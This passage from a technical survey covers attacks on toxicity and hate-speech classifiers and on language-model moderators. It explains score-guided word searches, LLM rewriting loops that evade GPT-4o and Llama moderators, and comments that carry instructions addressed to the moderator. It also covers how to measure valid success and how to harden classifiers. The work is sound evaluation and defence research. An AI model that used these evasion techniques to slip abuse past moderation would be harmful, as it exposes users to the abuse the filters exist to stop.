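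|---|---|---|---|
| the original | toxic | 9 | 0.94 |
| "clueless" masked | toxic | 8 | 0.81 |
| "this" masked | toxic | 9 | 0.93 |

An attacker who sees only the written verdict has decision-only access and can't tell which word matters more. A rating gives a rough score but hides small differences. The probability allows the same score-based search as Perspective's scores.

The probability comes from the way these models produce text. Before writing each token, the model gives every possible token a raw score, and these scores determine the probabilities. Llama Guard 2 writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token, as Furniturewala and Zubiaga explain. If $z_u$ and $z_s$ are the raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe", and the operator ignores all other tokens, then

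$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u} + e^{z_s}}.$$

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read these scores directly, but users of a hosted model can get them only if the service returns token probabilities.

These probabilities can be very close to 0 or 1. If masking one word lowers the probability from 0.9999 to 0.9990, a service that rounds to two decimals returns 1.00 both times. The difference $z_u - z_s$ falls from 9.2 to 6.9, so it is a better guide for the search when the tester has access to the raw scores.

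Whether an attack succeeds can also depend on whether the tester uses the model's verdict or its probability. A model that always writes the likelier word will write "safe" when the probability of "unsafe" is 0.35, but an operator who blocks everything above 0.30 would still block that comment. The tester has to use the operator's rule, just as with a classifier's threshold.

Some models choose their words partly at random, so the same comment may get different verdicts. An attacker could then estimate the probability of each verdict by submitting the same text repeatedly. Telling a probability of 0.94 from one of 0.81 with reasonable confidence takes about 50 submissions of each text, so ranking the seven words in the toy comment would take about 400 queries instead of eight. This method wouldn't work on a model that is nearly certain, because all 50 verdicts would probably be the same.

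Models that write out their reasoning before the verdict, such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard, complicate the search further, because the probability of the verdict depends on reasoning that may change from one run to the next. However, an attacker who can read the reasoning may find the offending word there and not need to rank the words.

The operator also needs a rule for answers that aren't valid labels. When Becker and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to give each of the 7,838 texts in the original dataset one of three labels, it answered with something else 29 times. If a site publishes everything the model doesn't explicitly label as hate, an attacker can succeed by causing an invalid answer. The tester should count these cases separately from comments the model classified as harmless.

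On unaltered texts, GPT-5-mini did about as well as the best dedicated detectors. It caught 91.8% of the hateful texts, and 81.7% of the texts it labelled hateful really were. Becker and colleagues used it only to label data and didn't attack it.

### Attacks on language-model moderators

There is little evidence on how well these moderators withstand word and character searches. In the most relevant test, *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) prompted two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, to classify tweets from Davidson's hate-speech dataset and comments from Jigsaw's first competition. The attacker saw only the model's verdict and attacked only texts that the model had classified correctly.

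The study compared an existing method, PromptAttack, with two new ones. PromptAttack asks a language model to alter the text in standard ways, such as adding typos, replacing words with synonyms or paraphrasing. In Static Deceptor, the simpler of the new methods, a language model rewrites the text, is told whether the new version passed and whether it was similar enough to the original, and tries again. Dynamic Deceptor adds a model that explains why the moderator flagged the text and another that turns the explanation into instructions for the next rewrite. Both new methods stop after eight rounds of feedback.

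| Attack | Llama-3-70B, tweets | Llama-3-70B, comments | GPT-4o, tweets | GPT-4o, comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptAttack | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Static Deceptor | 89.7% | 60.0% | 92.0% | 75.0% |
| Dynamic Deceptor | 98.9% | 86.0% | 96.8% | 75.0% |

Sultana and colleagues conclude from PromptAttack's results that minor changes don't easily mislead modern language models. They may be right, but the results are weak evidence because PromptAttack doesn't use the moderator's answers to decide what to change next. In TextBugger's tests, random word changes almost never fooled the older classifiers, although the guided attack did well against them. Sultana and colleagues didn't run TextFooler or any decision-only word search, so their test can't show whether a guided search for small changes would work.

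The high success rates for the two rewriting methods are also uncertain, because a language model judged whether each rewrite was similar enough to the original. When Llama-3-70B judged rewritten spam messages, it gave high scores to some that had lost much of the original text. In another test, GPT-4o wrote and checked the rewrites while Llama-3-70B remained the moderator. Success fell from 86% to 53% on the Jigsaw comments and from 98.9% to 93.1% on tweets. The stricter checker may explain much of the drop, but the model writing the attacks also changed.

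If the rewrites are still abusive, they make rate limits much less useful, because an attack that stops after eight rounds needs only a handful of decisions from the moderator, while TextFooler needed hundreds of scores. Dynamic Deceptor cost about seven cents per text with GPT-4o, and the simpler version cost 1.5 cents.

Language-model moderators are also vulnerable to comments that contain instructions addressed to them. Sultana and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, which succeeded on all the tweets and 44% of the comments against Llama-3-70B, but on only 2% of the tweets and none of the comments against GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to prioritise the operator's instructions. Testers should report such attacks separately, because their success rates reveal little about how well the model recognises a disguised insult.

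There is even less evidence on models built specifically for moderation. The gradient attack on Llama Guard 2 required the model's weights, and its success rate probably includes some texts that the model had already misjudged. TaeBench tested the first Llama Guard on a fixed collection of altered comments, without searching for changes that would fool that particular model. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) tests thirteen commercial and open moderation systems, but hides abuse with spacing and visual layout instead of searching for changes to words or letters.

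Published success rates for TextFooler, DeepWordBug or the decision-only searches are hard to find for ShieldGemma, the later versions of Llama Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard or Alibaba's Qwen3Guard models. Anyone can download these models, so a tester could run the searches locally, with no rate limit and on a version that doesn't change. The most useful test would be to attack the same comments twice with the site's own prompt, guided first by the model's token probabilities and then by only its written verdict.

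## Checking that the altered comment is still abusive

The rewriting attacks on language-model moderators reported high success rates, but some of the rewrites may no longer have been abusive. Attacks that change single words have the same problem. TaeBench, by Zhu and colleagues, includes a comment in which "sophomoric idiots" post examples of "their stupidity" on Facebook. The attack changed these phrases to "sophomoric organisations" and "their achievements", and the classifier was right to pass the altered comment. In another comment, "imbecile" became "knucklehead", which is still an insult. The attack success rate (ASR) counts both changes as successes.

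The valid success rate counts only successes that people still judge abusive. If an attack tries $N$ comments, gets $S$ of them past the classifier, and $V$ of those are still abusive, then

$$\frac{V}{N} = \frac{S}{N} \times \frac{V}{S}.$$

The first factor on the right is the ASR. The tester estimates the second by asking people to read a random sample of the comments that passed.

### How one word can remove the abuse

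When an insult depends on a single word, a search that ranks words by importance will usually try to replace that word first. Hate speech also depends on whom the comment is about. Here are three alterations of an invented comment, "left-handers are a burden":

| Altered comment | Same group? | Still hostile? |
|---|---|---|
| lefties are a burden | yes | yes |
| latecomers are a burden | no | yes |
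| left-handers are a blessing | yes | no |

A site that bans hate speech but allows ordinary rudeness would probably publish the comment about latecomers, while a site that bans all insults might remove it. The tester therefore needs a definition of "still abusive" that matches the site's rules.

Attacks often target group names because classifiers rely heavily on them. Group names made up six of the 15 words that Shen and colleagues found most influential for Perspective, and ten of the 15 for OpenAI's text-moderation model, counting parts of names such as "pacific".

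### What readers made of altered reviews

The most detailed studies of this problem used film and business reviews. Changing a word or two can reverse the opinion in a short review, so these results are more relevant to abuse than results on news topics. But they can't establish how often altered abusive comments stop being abusive.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked crowd workers whether two synonym-swapping attacks preserved the meaning of the text they altered. For each attack and dataset, ten people rated each of 100 successful alterations from 1 (strongly disagree that the meaning was preserved) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's alterations averaged 3.28 and those of a genetic search averaged 2.70. Both are well below 4, the average that would indicate agreement.

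They then tightened TextFooler's limits until the ratings reached about 4. A replacement word now needed a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the original word, up from 0.5. The whole text needed a similarity of 0.98 under a different sentence encoder, and a grammar checker rejected any new errors. The attack's success rate against BERT classifiers collapsed:

| Dataset | Success, usual limits | Success, strict limits | Meaning rating, usual → strict |
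|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 → 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 → 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 → 4.18 |

The success rate also fell by 80 to 87 percentage points on two datasets of sentence pairs, for which nobody rated the meaning. The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Removing it raised the success rate on short film reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%.

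Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. But 10.6% is not a valid success rate, because they chose limits that made the average rating acceptable, and such limits also exclude many individual changes that readers would have accepted. Preserving the meaning is also a stricter requirement than preserving the label. Changing "idiot" to "coward" alters what the writer said, but the comment is still an insult.

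Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured whether altered texts keep both their label and their meaning. They showed 378 people reviews of up to 50 words, some original and some altered by one of nine word-swapping attacks. Participants correctly labelled 88.8% of the originals as positive or negative, but only 71.9% of the altered texts. For texts altered by TextFooler, the figure was 85.9%, which was not significantly different from the originals. But when participants saw the original and altered versions together, they gave TextFooler only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving the meaning. An attack can therefore score poorly on preserving meaning even when it nearly always preserves the label.

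Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study mislabelled 28.1% of the altered texts and 11.2% of the originals. The paper attributes all of the errors on altered texts to the attacks, but the alterations account for only about 17 percentage points. A test on abusive comments also needs readers to label the unaltered comments, because they will disagree with some of the dataset's labels on those too.

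The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether participants chose the right label. This suggests that limiting the number of changed words does little to keep an altered comment abusive, at least for attacks that already replace the words that matter most.

### People as attackers

A person might find better replacements than a program. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had 43 crowd workers alter 170 film reviews one word at a time. The workers could see which words mattered most to the classifier and how each change affected its confidence. Other people then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews and of versions produced by four programs.

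The next table shows how often each method succeeded and how many of its successes kept their original sentiment. The last column gives the share of altered texts that participants labelled correctly in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, which included the same four programs:

| Attacker | Success rate, film reviews | Sentiment kept, film reviews | Correct label, texts up to 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|
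| People | 48.8% | 58% | not tested |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 85.9% |
| PSO (particle-swarm search) | 100% | 82% | 63.5% |
| BAE (masked language model) | 43.0% | 82% | 55.4% |
| Fast genetic search | 38.2% | 86% | 84.2% |

People had a higher ASR than BAE and the genetic search, but their valid success rate was the lowest of all, at 0.488 × 0.58 = 28%. TextFooler's valid success rate was about 92%. These figures are probably a little high, because Mozes and colleagues left out texts whose average rating was exactly neutral.

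When people altered reviews to fool the classifier, 58% of the successful alterations kept the original sentiment, compared with 90% of the failed ones. The classifier's output often changed because the review's sentiment had changed. A tester should therefore sample only successful alterations for rating, since including failures would make the attack look more valid than it is.

The programs did better on the film reviews than on the shorter texts, and BAE had the largest gap. Leaving out the neutral ratings may explain part of this, but length probably matters too. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", and raters still gave the review the lowest possible score because the rest was so negative. A one-line insult has no other text to make up for a bad replacement, so the results for shorter texts are probably the better guide to how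 the programs would do on abusive comments.

### How much of TaeBench is still toxic

Zhu and colleagues checked altered abuse directly by drawing a sample of about 200 texts after each stage of filtering. Three people judged whether each text was toxic, three judged whether a person could plausibly have written it, and a fourth settled disagreements.

| After this stage | Texts left | Toxic | Natural |
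|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Removing duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Checking grammar | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Removing unnatural text | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Removing non-toxic text | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

Only 28% of the texts survived, largely because 69% of those removed were duplicates. Of the 475,248 distinct texts, 56% survived.

The last filter removed 137,110 texts that at least one of two models had classified as not toxic. Based on the raters' percentages, about 353,000 texts were toxic before this stage and 249,000 after it, so roughly 104,000 of the removed texts (76%) were toxic. This estimate is imprecise because it relies on samples of 200, but more than half of the removed texts were probably toxic. The filter made the collection cleaner but also discarded many usable abusive texts.

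The remaining 5.8% of texts, which were non-toxic, distort the miss rate most when a classifier misses little abuse. NeMo Guardrails let through 8.9% of the altered Jigsaw texts. If 5.8% of those Jigsaw texts were also non-toxic and NeMo Guardrails correctly let them all through, it missed only about 3% of the abusive texts. The same correction would lower Llama Guard's miss rate only from 77% to about 76%.

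The raters' instructions defined toxicity so broadly that even a polite, non-explicit request for sex advice counted as toxic. The 88.5% of texts rated toxic may therefore include some that were no longer insults. Zhu and colleagues also don't report how many of the original comments the raters would have called toxic, so we can't tell from the figures how much toxicity the attacks removed.

Naturalness matters less for abuse than for, say, a phishing email. The recipient of a clumsily worded insult will still understand it, and the sender may not care that it looks odd. A tester should report naturalness separately instead of excluding every strange but abusive comment from the valid success rate.

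### Valid success rates for hate speech

Shen and colleagues applied a stricter test to their altered hate speech, counting a text as equally hateful only if it was still hateful and still about the same group. Three of them read altered versions of 30 texts for each attack and detector. The published percentages fit totals of 21 to 30 texts, so the raters apparently judged only the altered texts that got past the detector, as the valid success rate requires.

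Here are the results for Perspective, along with the valid success rates for all three detectors. The restricted version of TextFooler could not change words that refer to identity groups.

| Attack | ASR, Perspective | Equally hateful, Perspective | Valid, Perspective | Valid, OpenAI text-moderation | Valid, TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 78.2% | 76.0% | 59% | 64% | 61% |
| TextBugger | 84.9% | 84.6% | 72% | 74% | 78% |
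| PWWS | 93.3% | 71.4% | 67% | 75% | 68% |
| TextFooler | 96.6% | 73.3% | 71% | 90% | 84% |
| TextFooler, restricted | 85.2% | 95.4% | 81% | 92% | 95% |
| Paraphrase | 82.4% | 34.8% | 29% | 42% | 33% |

On Perspective, TextFooler's attack success rate was about 12 percentage points higher than TextBugger's, but their valid success rates were almost the same. Nearly a quarter of DeepWordBug's successes were invalid, even though it only misspells words. According to Shen and colleagues, altered comments mostly failed the validity check because the words for identity groups had been changed too much. A badly misspelled group name can leave the reader unsure whom the comment is about.

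Paraphrasing had by far the lowest valid success rate but needed the fewest queries per valid success. Against Perspective, it used about 66 queries for each text that passed and was equally hateful, compared with about 465 for TextFooler. An attacker willing to read the paraphrases and throw away the bad ones could therefore still find paraphrasing efficient.

### Protecting the group names

The restricted attack had a lower ASR on Perspective than ordinary TextFooler, 85.2% against 96.6%, but a higher valid success rate:

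$$0.966 \times 0.733 \approx 0.71, \qquad 0.852 \times 0.954 \approx 0.81.$$

TextFooler stops as soon as the classifier labels an altered comment non-toxic, even if it has replaced the group name. If it isn't allowed to replace the name, it has to keep searching, and it often finds a version that keeps the name and still passes. The valid success rate can therefore be low even when the classifier isn't robust, because the attack stopped at invalid versions when valid ones existed.

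There are too few ratings to be sure of this ranking. TextFooler's 73.3% is consistent with 22 out of 30 texts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 86%. Even if its ASR were exact, its valid success rate could be anywhere from 54% to 83%. The restricted attack's 95.4% is consistent with 21 out of 22, which would put its valid success rate between 67% and 85%. A tester would need ratings for about 250 successful alterations to estimate a share near 80% to within five points.

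The ASRs for the restricted attack may also come from a small sample. They were 85.2%, 95.5% and 95.2% on the three detectors. The unrestricted results imply samples of 119, 114 and 120 texts, but no whole number of successes out of those totals gives the restricted rates. Fewer than 30 texts for each detector could give them, for example 23 successes out of 27, 21 out of 22 and 20 out of 21.

Becker and colleagues repeated both versions of TextFooler in their 2026 rerun. These are their results on the original texts, with valid success rates calculated from their ratings of ten altered texts per attack and detector:

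| Detector | ASR, unrestricted | ASR, restricted | Valid, unrestricted | Valid, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 96.6% | 85.7% | 77% | 86% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 99.1% | 82.5% | 69% | 83% |
| TweetHate | 97.5% | 91.7% | 88% | 83% |

The restricted attack again had the higher valid success rate on Perspective, and also on omni-moderation, but not on TweetHate. With ten ratings, changing one judgement moves the valid success rate by eight to ten points, so the order on TweetHate could easily be chance. The restriction also made the attack slower, raising the average on Perspective from 322 to 450 queries per text.

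The ratings help explain why the unrestricted attack did so well against omni-moderation. All ten of its altered texts were still hateful, but three were no longer about the same group. Becker and colleagues suggest that the model may have been right not to flag some of these as hate speech.

The restricted attack's ASR fell from 95.5% on the older text-moderation model to 82.5% on omni-moderation, which is some evidence that omni-moderation resists valid attacks better. Its ASR was also below 90% on two other sets of texts, at 83.3% and 87.6%. But if the older result came from 22 texts, its confidence interval would run from 78% to 99%, which includes all three newer rates. The comparison also uses the same threshold for both models.

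Requiring the altered comment to target the same group as the original may be too strict for a site with broader rules. In the rerun, nine of TextFooler's ten altered texts for Perspective were still hateful, but only eight also targeted the same group. Counting every hateful text would raise the valid success rate from 77% to 87%.

### When raters disagree

Shen and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.788 for their ratings. This measure compares the observed disagreement between raters, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

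$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If three-quarters of the texts were equally hateful, two raters answering at random in those proportions would disagree on 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of them. An alpha of 0.788 would then mean that two raters disagreed on about 8% of the texts, which is good agreement. But the raters were the researchers, who study hate speech and knew what the attacks were supposed to do. Ordinary readers might disagree more.

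Crowd workers agreed much less about whether a change preserved the meaning. In the ratings that Morris and colleagues collected, an average of only 5.1 out of 10 people chose the most popular of the five answers. This question leaves more room for opinion than whether a comment is an insult.

When raters disagree, the rule for combining their answers can change the result. Suppose each of three raters has an 80% chance of calling a borderline comment abusive, independently of the others. A majority will call it abusive 90% of the time, but all three will do so only 51% of the time. A tester should choose the rule before collecting ratings and publish the individual answers.

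The wording of the question also affects raters' answers. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two texts "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. That would inflate the attack's success rate, because raters could call "you are an idiot" and "you are an artist" similar even though only the first is abusive. It is safer to show raters the altered comment without the original and ask whether it breaks the site's rules. Like the person receiving the comment, they then have no original to help them decode a misspelling.

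Raters should also see unaltered abusive comments and harmless ones, so that they can't assume every text was once an insult. Dyrmishi and colleagues similarly shuffled originals with altered texts and made sure nobody in that part of the test saw both versions of the same review.

### Language models as judges

Reading hundreds of abusive comments is slow and unpleasant, so a tester may want a language model to do it. GPT-5-mini, which Becker and colleagues used to label the original dataset, agreed with the human labels on 86.4% of the texts. It mislabeled 748 non-hateful texts as hateful but only 270 hateful texts as non-hateful. A model with this tendency would accept some altered comments that are no longer abusive, which would inflate an attack's valid success rate.

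If the judge's error rates are known, the tester can correct for them. Let $r$ be the share of abusive texts that the judge calls abusive, $f$ the share of harmless texts that it calls abusive, and $j$ the share of successful alterations that it calls abusive. The true share is then

$$v = \frac{j - f}{r - f}.$$

GPT-5-mini's results give $r = 0.918$ and $f = 0.178$. If the model labeled 70% of an attack's successes abusive, the corrected share would be 71%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If it labeled 45% abusive, the corrected share would be 37%. The correction therefore matters most for attacks that often remove the abuse, such as paraphrasing.

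However, these error rates come from unaltered texts. An attack selects wording that misleads one model, and the same wording may mislead the judge. TaeBench's last filter used two judges: a small Mistral language model with an accuracy of 76%, and a RoBERTa classifier that caught 93% of toxic texts after training on human ratings. Both judges had to label a text toxic for it to pass. Based on the human raters' percentages, the pair rejected about 29% of the toxic texts. Measuring validity with this pair would have put the share of toxic texts at 66%, compared with 88% according to the human raters.

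The risk is greater when the judge and the classifier have similar training. Omni-moderation had an F1 of 0.838 on the dataset labelled by people and 0.891 on the new dataset labelled by GPT-5-mini. Becker and colleagues think the second score was probably higher because OpenAI made both models, although the texts also differed. If a judge misses the same kinds of abuse as the classifier, it will reject comments that evaded the classifier and were still abusive. The valid success rate will then be too low, and the classifier will look more robust than it is.

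GPT-5-mini was also much less reliable on texts about some groups than others, with an F1 of 0.959 for Christians and 0.754 for Asian people. A single correction for the whole dataset would hide this difference, so a tester comparing how well a classifier protects different groups needs human ratings for each group.

A language model can still save work by sorting the altered comments into accepted and rejected ones. People then rate a random sample from each group. If the model accepts a share $a$ of the comments, and people find that a share $v_a$ of the accepted sample and $v_r$ of the rejected sample are abusive, the estimated share of all altered comments that are abusive is $a v_a + (1-a) v_r$. This estimate doesn't depend on the model being accurate, though a good model makes it more precise for the same number of human ratings.

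## Retesting a classifier after it has been hardened

Once raters have confirmed that some altered comments are still abusive, the developer can label them toxic, add them to the training data and retrain the classifier. This is called adversarial training. The tester must then check whether the new classifier detects disguised insults in general or only those that resemble its training examples.

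### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier $F$ to reduce its loss $J$ on labelled comments. Adversarial training adds the loss on altered versions:

$$\min_F\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,J(F(x), y) + \lambda\, J(F(x'), y)\,\big],$$

where $x'$ is an altered version of comment $x$, $y$ is the label of the original, and $\lambda$ sets how much the altered versions count. The altered version keeps the original's label. If an attack turned "you are an idiot" into "you are an artist" and nobody removed that example, the classifier would learn that calling someone an artist is abuse.

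Developers can create the altered versions before or during training. Ebrahimi and colleagues generated new HotFlip examples throughout training, so the examples targeted the model's current weaknesses. In Bespalov and colleagues' pseudocode for ToxicTrap, the developer trains a model on ordinary data, attacks it once, and continues training with those examples added. This takes less computation, but the examples don't cover weaknesses that appear later.

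### Stored comments and fresh searches

A tester can retest the new classifier on a stored set of altered comments, or run the search again on the new model. Here are invented scores for a classifier with a threshold of 0.5:

| Comment | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| only a clueless fool would post this | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| only a witless dunce would post this | 0.48 | 0.91 |
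| only a witless ninny would post this | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The original search stopped when it found "witless dunce", so the stored set contains only that version. The hardened classifier catches it, so the defence would appear to work in a retest on the stored set. A fresh search could still find "witless ninny", which gets past both the original classifier and the hardened one.

If an altered comment stored from the earlier attack passes the new classifier, at least one permitted alteration still works, but if it fails, another might succeed. Retesting stored comments therefore gives a lower bound on how many of the same original comments an attacker could get through with the same permitted edits. A fresh search also gives a lower bound, so a tester should run both and count a comment as evaded if either succeeds.

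Stored sets also make a defence look more effective than it is, because the comments in them were selected for fooling an earlier model. Many will have scored just below that model's threshold, and any retraining would push some of them back above it. TaeBench, Zhu and colleagues' collection of altered comments, seems to show this effect. Each of its Jigsaw texts had fooled one of two local DistilBERT classifiers. When Zhu and colleagues trained another DistilBERT on ordinary Jigsaw data, with no defence, it caught 25% of the test texts. A tester can measure this effect by retraining the original classifier without altered comments and scoring the stored set again.

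Stored sets are still useful as a quick check for old weaknesses that have returned, and they need only one query per comment.

### HotFlip's remaining successes

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked their retrained news classifier afresh and compared their method with two others:

| Altered examples used in training | Errors on unaltered news | HotFlip's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.27% | 98.16% |
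| Random letter changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise added to the letters' vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip's letter changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's changes worked best and slightly reduced errors on ordinary text. Training on random letter changes barely helped, which suggests that the training examples have to target the model's weaknesses.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute most of the remaining successes to the difference between the searches used in training and testing. To save time during training, they computed one gradient and applied all the best-ranked flips at once, changing 20% of the characters. The test used beam search, a stronger attack that computes a new gradient after each flip.

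This is plausible, but they didn't train a classifier against beam search to check it. They also trained and tested with letter replacements only, because insertions and deletions take much longer to generate. The 69.32% therefore doesn't show how the classifier would handle an insertion such as "idiiot".

### ToxicTrap against its retrained classifiers

Bespalov and colleagues retrained three toxicity classifiers, then ran new ToxicTrap attacks on them. They retrained all three on examples from ToxicTrap, and also retrained the tweet classifier on examples from five other attacks, including adapted versions of TextBugger and A2T.

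| Classifier | Training examples | Success rate | Queries per comment | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | ordinary | 72.2% | 48 | 19% |
| Tweets | plus ToxicTrap | 11.2% | 75 | 33% |
| Tweets | plus five other attacks | 6.1% | 78 | 33% |
| Jigsaw, toxic or not | ordinary | 99.3% | 48 | 7% |
| Jigsaw, toxic or not | plus ToxicTrap | 60.3% | 104 | 13% |
| Jigsaw, several labels | ordinary | 98.8% | 49 | 7% |
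| Jigsaw, several labels | plus ToxicTrap | 71.7% | 91 | 12% |

The tweet classifier improved far more than the two Jigsaw classifiers. Toxic examples make up about 83% of the tweet training data but 5% of the Jigsaw data, so altered toxic comments may have had more influence on the tweet classifier. Bespalov and colleagues don't test this explanation.

The Jigsaw results also make it less likely that attacks keep working mainly because the search is stronger at test time. ToxicTrap used the same greedy search to make the training examples and to test the retrained classifiers, yet it still succeeded on 60% to 72% of comments. Making the examples only once, before retraining, may have weakened the defence.

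Even after retraining, the first Jigsaw classifier misses most toxic comments under attack. Its average recall across toxic and harmless comments was 0.811, which implies that it caught roughly 63% of unaltered toxic comments. The attack succeeded on 60.3% of those, so about 75% of all toxic comments would get through, compared with more than 99% before retraining.

The 6.1% for tweets looks much better, but it calls for caution, partly because ToxicTrap was not entirely new to the classifier. Bespalov and colleagues call it an unseen attack in this test because they trained the classifier on examples from the other five attacks. Among those five, the adapted TextBugger makes the same character edits as ToxicTrap, and A2T draws synonyms from the same 20 nearest neighbours. The classifier had therefore seen every kind of edit ToxicTrap makes, though not its search or its combination of edits.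 A tougher test would leave a whole kind of edit out of training.

The hardened classifiers were tested only with greedy searches. On the original tweet classifier, beam search succeeded 90% of the time and greedy search 72%, and that gap may remain after retraining. The successful alterations changed a third of the words on average, so raters might reject more of them than before.

Training on the five attacks lowered recall on ordinary tweets from 0.71 to 0.64. This recall is averaged over hate speech, offensive language and neither, so the classifier may have missed more abuse, confused hate speech with merely offensive language, or flagged more harmless tweets. The last would help explain the low attack success rate, because a classifier that flags almost everything is hard to evade. Training on ToxicTrap alone raised recall slightly, to 0.72, and Bespalov and colleagues recommend it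 as the default.

### False alarms after retraining

Zhu and colleagues trained DistilBERT and Detoxify with different additions to the Jigsaw data. They tested both on stored altered abuse and, to measure false alarms, on their altered harmless comments:

| Classifier | Altered texts added to training | Altered abuse missed | Altered harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | none | 75.0% | 56.4% |
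| DistilBERT | abusive only | 14.6% | 75.1% |
| DistilBERT | abusive and harmless | 12.7% | 65.5% |
| DistilBERT | abusive and harmless, balanced | 16.3% | 53.0% |
| Detoxify | none | 54.3% | 1.6% |
| Detoxify | abusive only | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| Detoxify | abusive and harmless | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| Detoxify | abusive and harmless, balanced | 22.9% | 4.0% |

After training on altered abusive comments, both classifiers missed far less abuse but flagged more harmless text. The likely cause is that nearly all the altered comments in the training data were toxic. Zhu and colleagues added 197,734 altered comments to about 1.48 million Jigsaw comments, which raised the toxic share from roughly 5% to 16%. A classifier can reduce its training loss by treating misspellings and odd synonyms as signs of abuse. It might then flag "what a lovley garden" because most of the misspelled comments in its training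 data were insults.

The remedy was to add altered harmless texts to the training data, so that odd wording was no longer a sign of abuse. Only about 1,500 were available, fewer than one for every 130 altered abusive texts, and at first they made a modest difference. Repeating them until the two groups were balanced brought DistilBERT's false alarms slightly below their starting level. Its misses rose from 12.7% to 16.3%, still far below the original 75%. The repair was partial because DistilBERT still flagged more than half of the altered harmless texts, and Detoxify's false alarm rate was still higher than before.

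The test behind these rates contains only harmless texts that had fooled another classifier, so the rates don't mean that DistilBERT would flag half the harmless comments on a website. All these versions of DistilBERT had an F1 between 80% and 82% on the ordinary Jigsaw test. A tester should also measure false alarms on harmless comments with everyday typing mistakes.

The two classifiers seem to have been tested on different sets of harmless texts. Zhu and colleagues say both were tested on the 1,575 Jigsaw comments, but no whole number out of 1,575 gives Detoxify's 23.02% or 3.97%. All of Detoxify's rates do match whole numbers out of 126, the number of altered harmless tweets. If Detoxify was tested on those tweets, its false alarms rose from 2 to 29 and then fell to 5. The increase is large enough to be real, but the 23.02% rate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 31%.

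The training and test texts in Zhu and colleagues' study came from different original comments but the same 25 attack recipes, and nobody searched for new ways past the retrained classifiers. The drop in DistilBERT's misses from 75.0% to 14.6% therefore shows that it learned to recognise those recipes' output, although Zhu and colleagues also describe the test as one against unseen attacks. The drop can't be compared with ToxicTrap's success rates, which come from fresh attacks.

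Filtering the training texts for quality made little difference. Training on an equally large sample of unfiltered altered texts cut DistilBERT's misses to 16.6% and Detoxify's to 22.9%.

### Repairing the text first

A site can clean each comment before scoring it instead of retraining the classifier. Kurita and colleagues built a model that predicts each original word in a disguised comment from the letters of the disguised word and the words around it. The surrounding words matter because "duck" can be a disguised profanity or a bird. They trained the model on web text and comments in which they had disguised 70% of the words, then fed its output to a toxicity classifier.

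On Wikipedia comments and offensive tweets, repairing the spelling handled misspellings and look-alike letters better than several strong alternatives. The classifier remained vulnerable to repeated harmless phrases that diluted the abuse, because they contained no misspellings to repair. Training on disguised comments also helped, but it made the classifier worse on unaltered text.

The attack program in these tests never queried the classifier, so it couldn't adapt. The repair model had also been trained on the same kinds of misspelling that the program used. Kurita and colleagues point out that the repair model requires information about how an attacker will disguise words, but not about which words.

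Unicode normalisation and conversion tables for look-alike letters are simpler and need no training. The Polish cleaning step recovered about 70% of the F1 that the safety classifier had lost to leetspeak, but the developers tested it only on their own substitutions, not against an attacker who could adapt.

To test cleaning against an adaptive attacker, the tester has to run the search against the whole system, with the cleaning step in front of the classifier. If the step converts every Cyrillic "о" to a Latin "o", that edit no longer lowers the score, and the search will try another misspelling or a synonym. The tester should report success rates for both look-alike letters and the full attack, because the first could fall to zero while the second hardly changes.

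### Averaging several classifiers

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, combine rewriting with an ensemble of five classifiers. A Llama model rewrites each comment several times, and each classifier scores the original and all the rewrites. The basic version takes a plain average of these scores. With ten rewrites, it would average 55 scores, 11 from each classifier. If a single classifier gave "only a witless dunce would post this" 0.48 and two rewrites 0.84 and 0.90, the average would be 0.74 and the site would block the comment.

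The highest success rate among four attacks on a BERT classifier was 75.0%. Ordinary adversarial training reduced it only to 63.4%. Rewriting and averaging reduced it to 31.9% with BERT alone and to 19.7% with five classifiers. Most of that improvement came from the rewriting.

These rates are for tweets about rumours. Chai and colleagues report that the approach also improved robustness on hate speech and extremist posts, but put those figures in an appendix. The hate-speech test set has only 100 comments, so the margins of error there would be wide.

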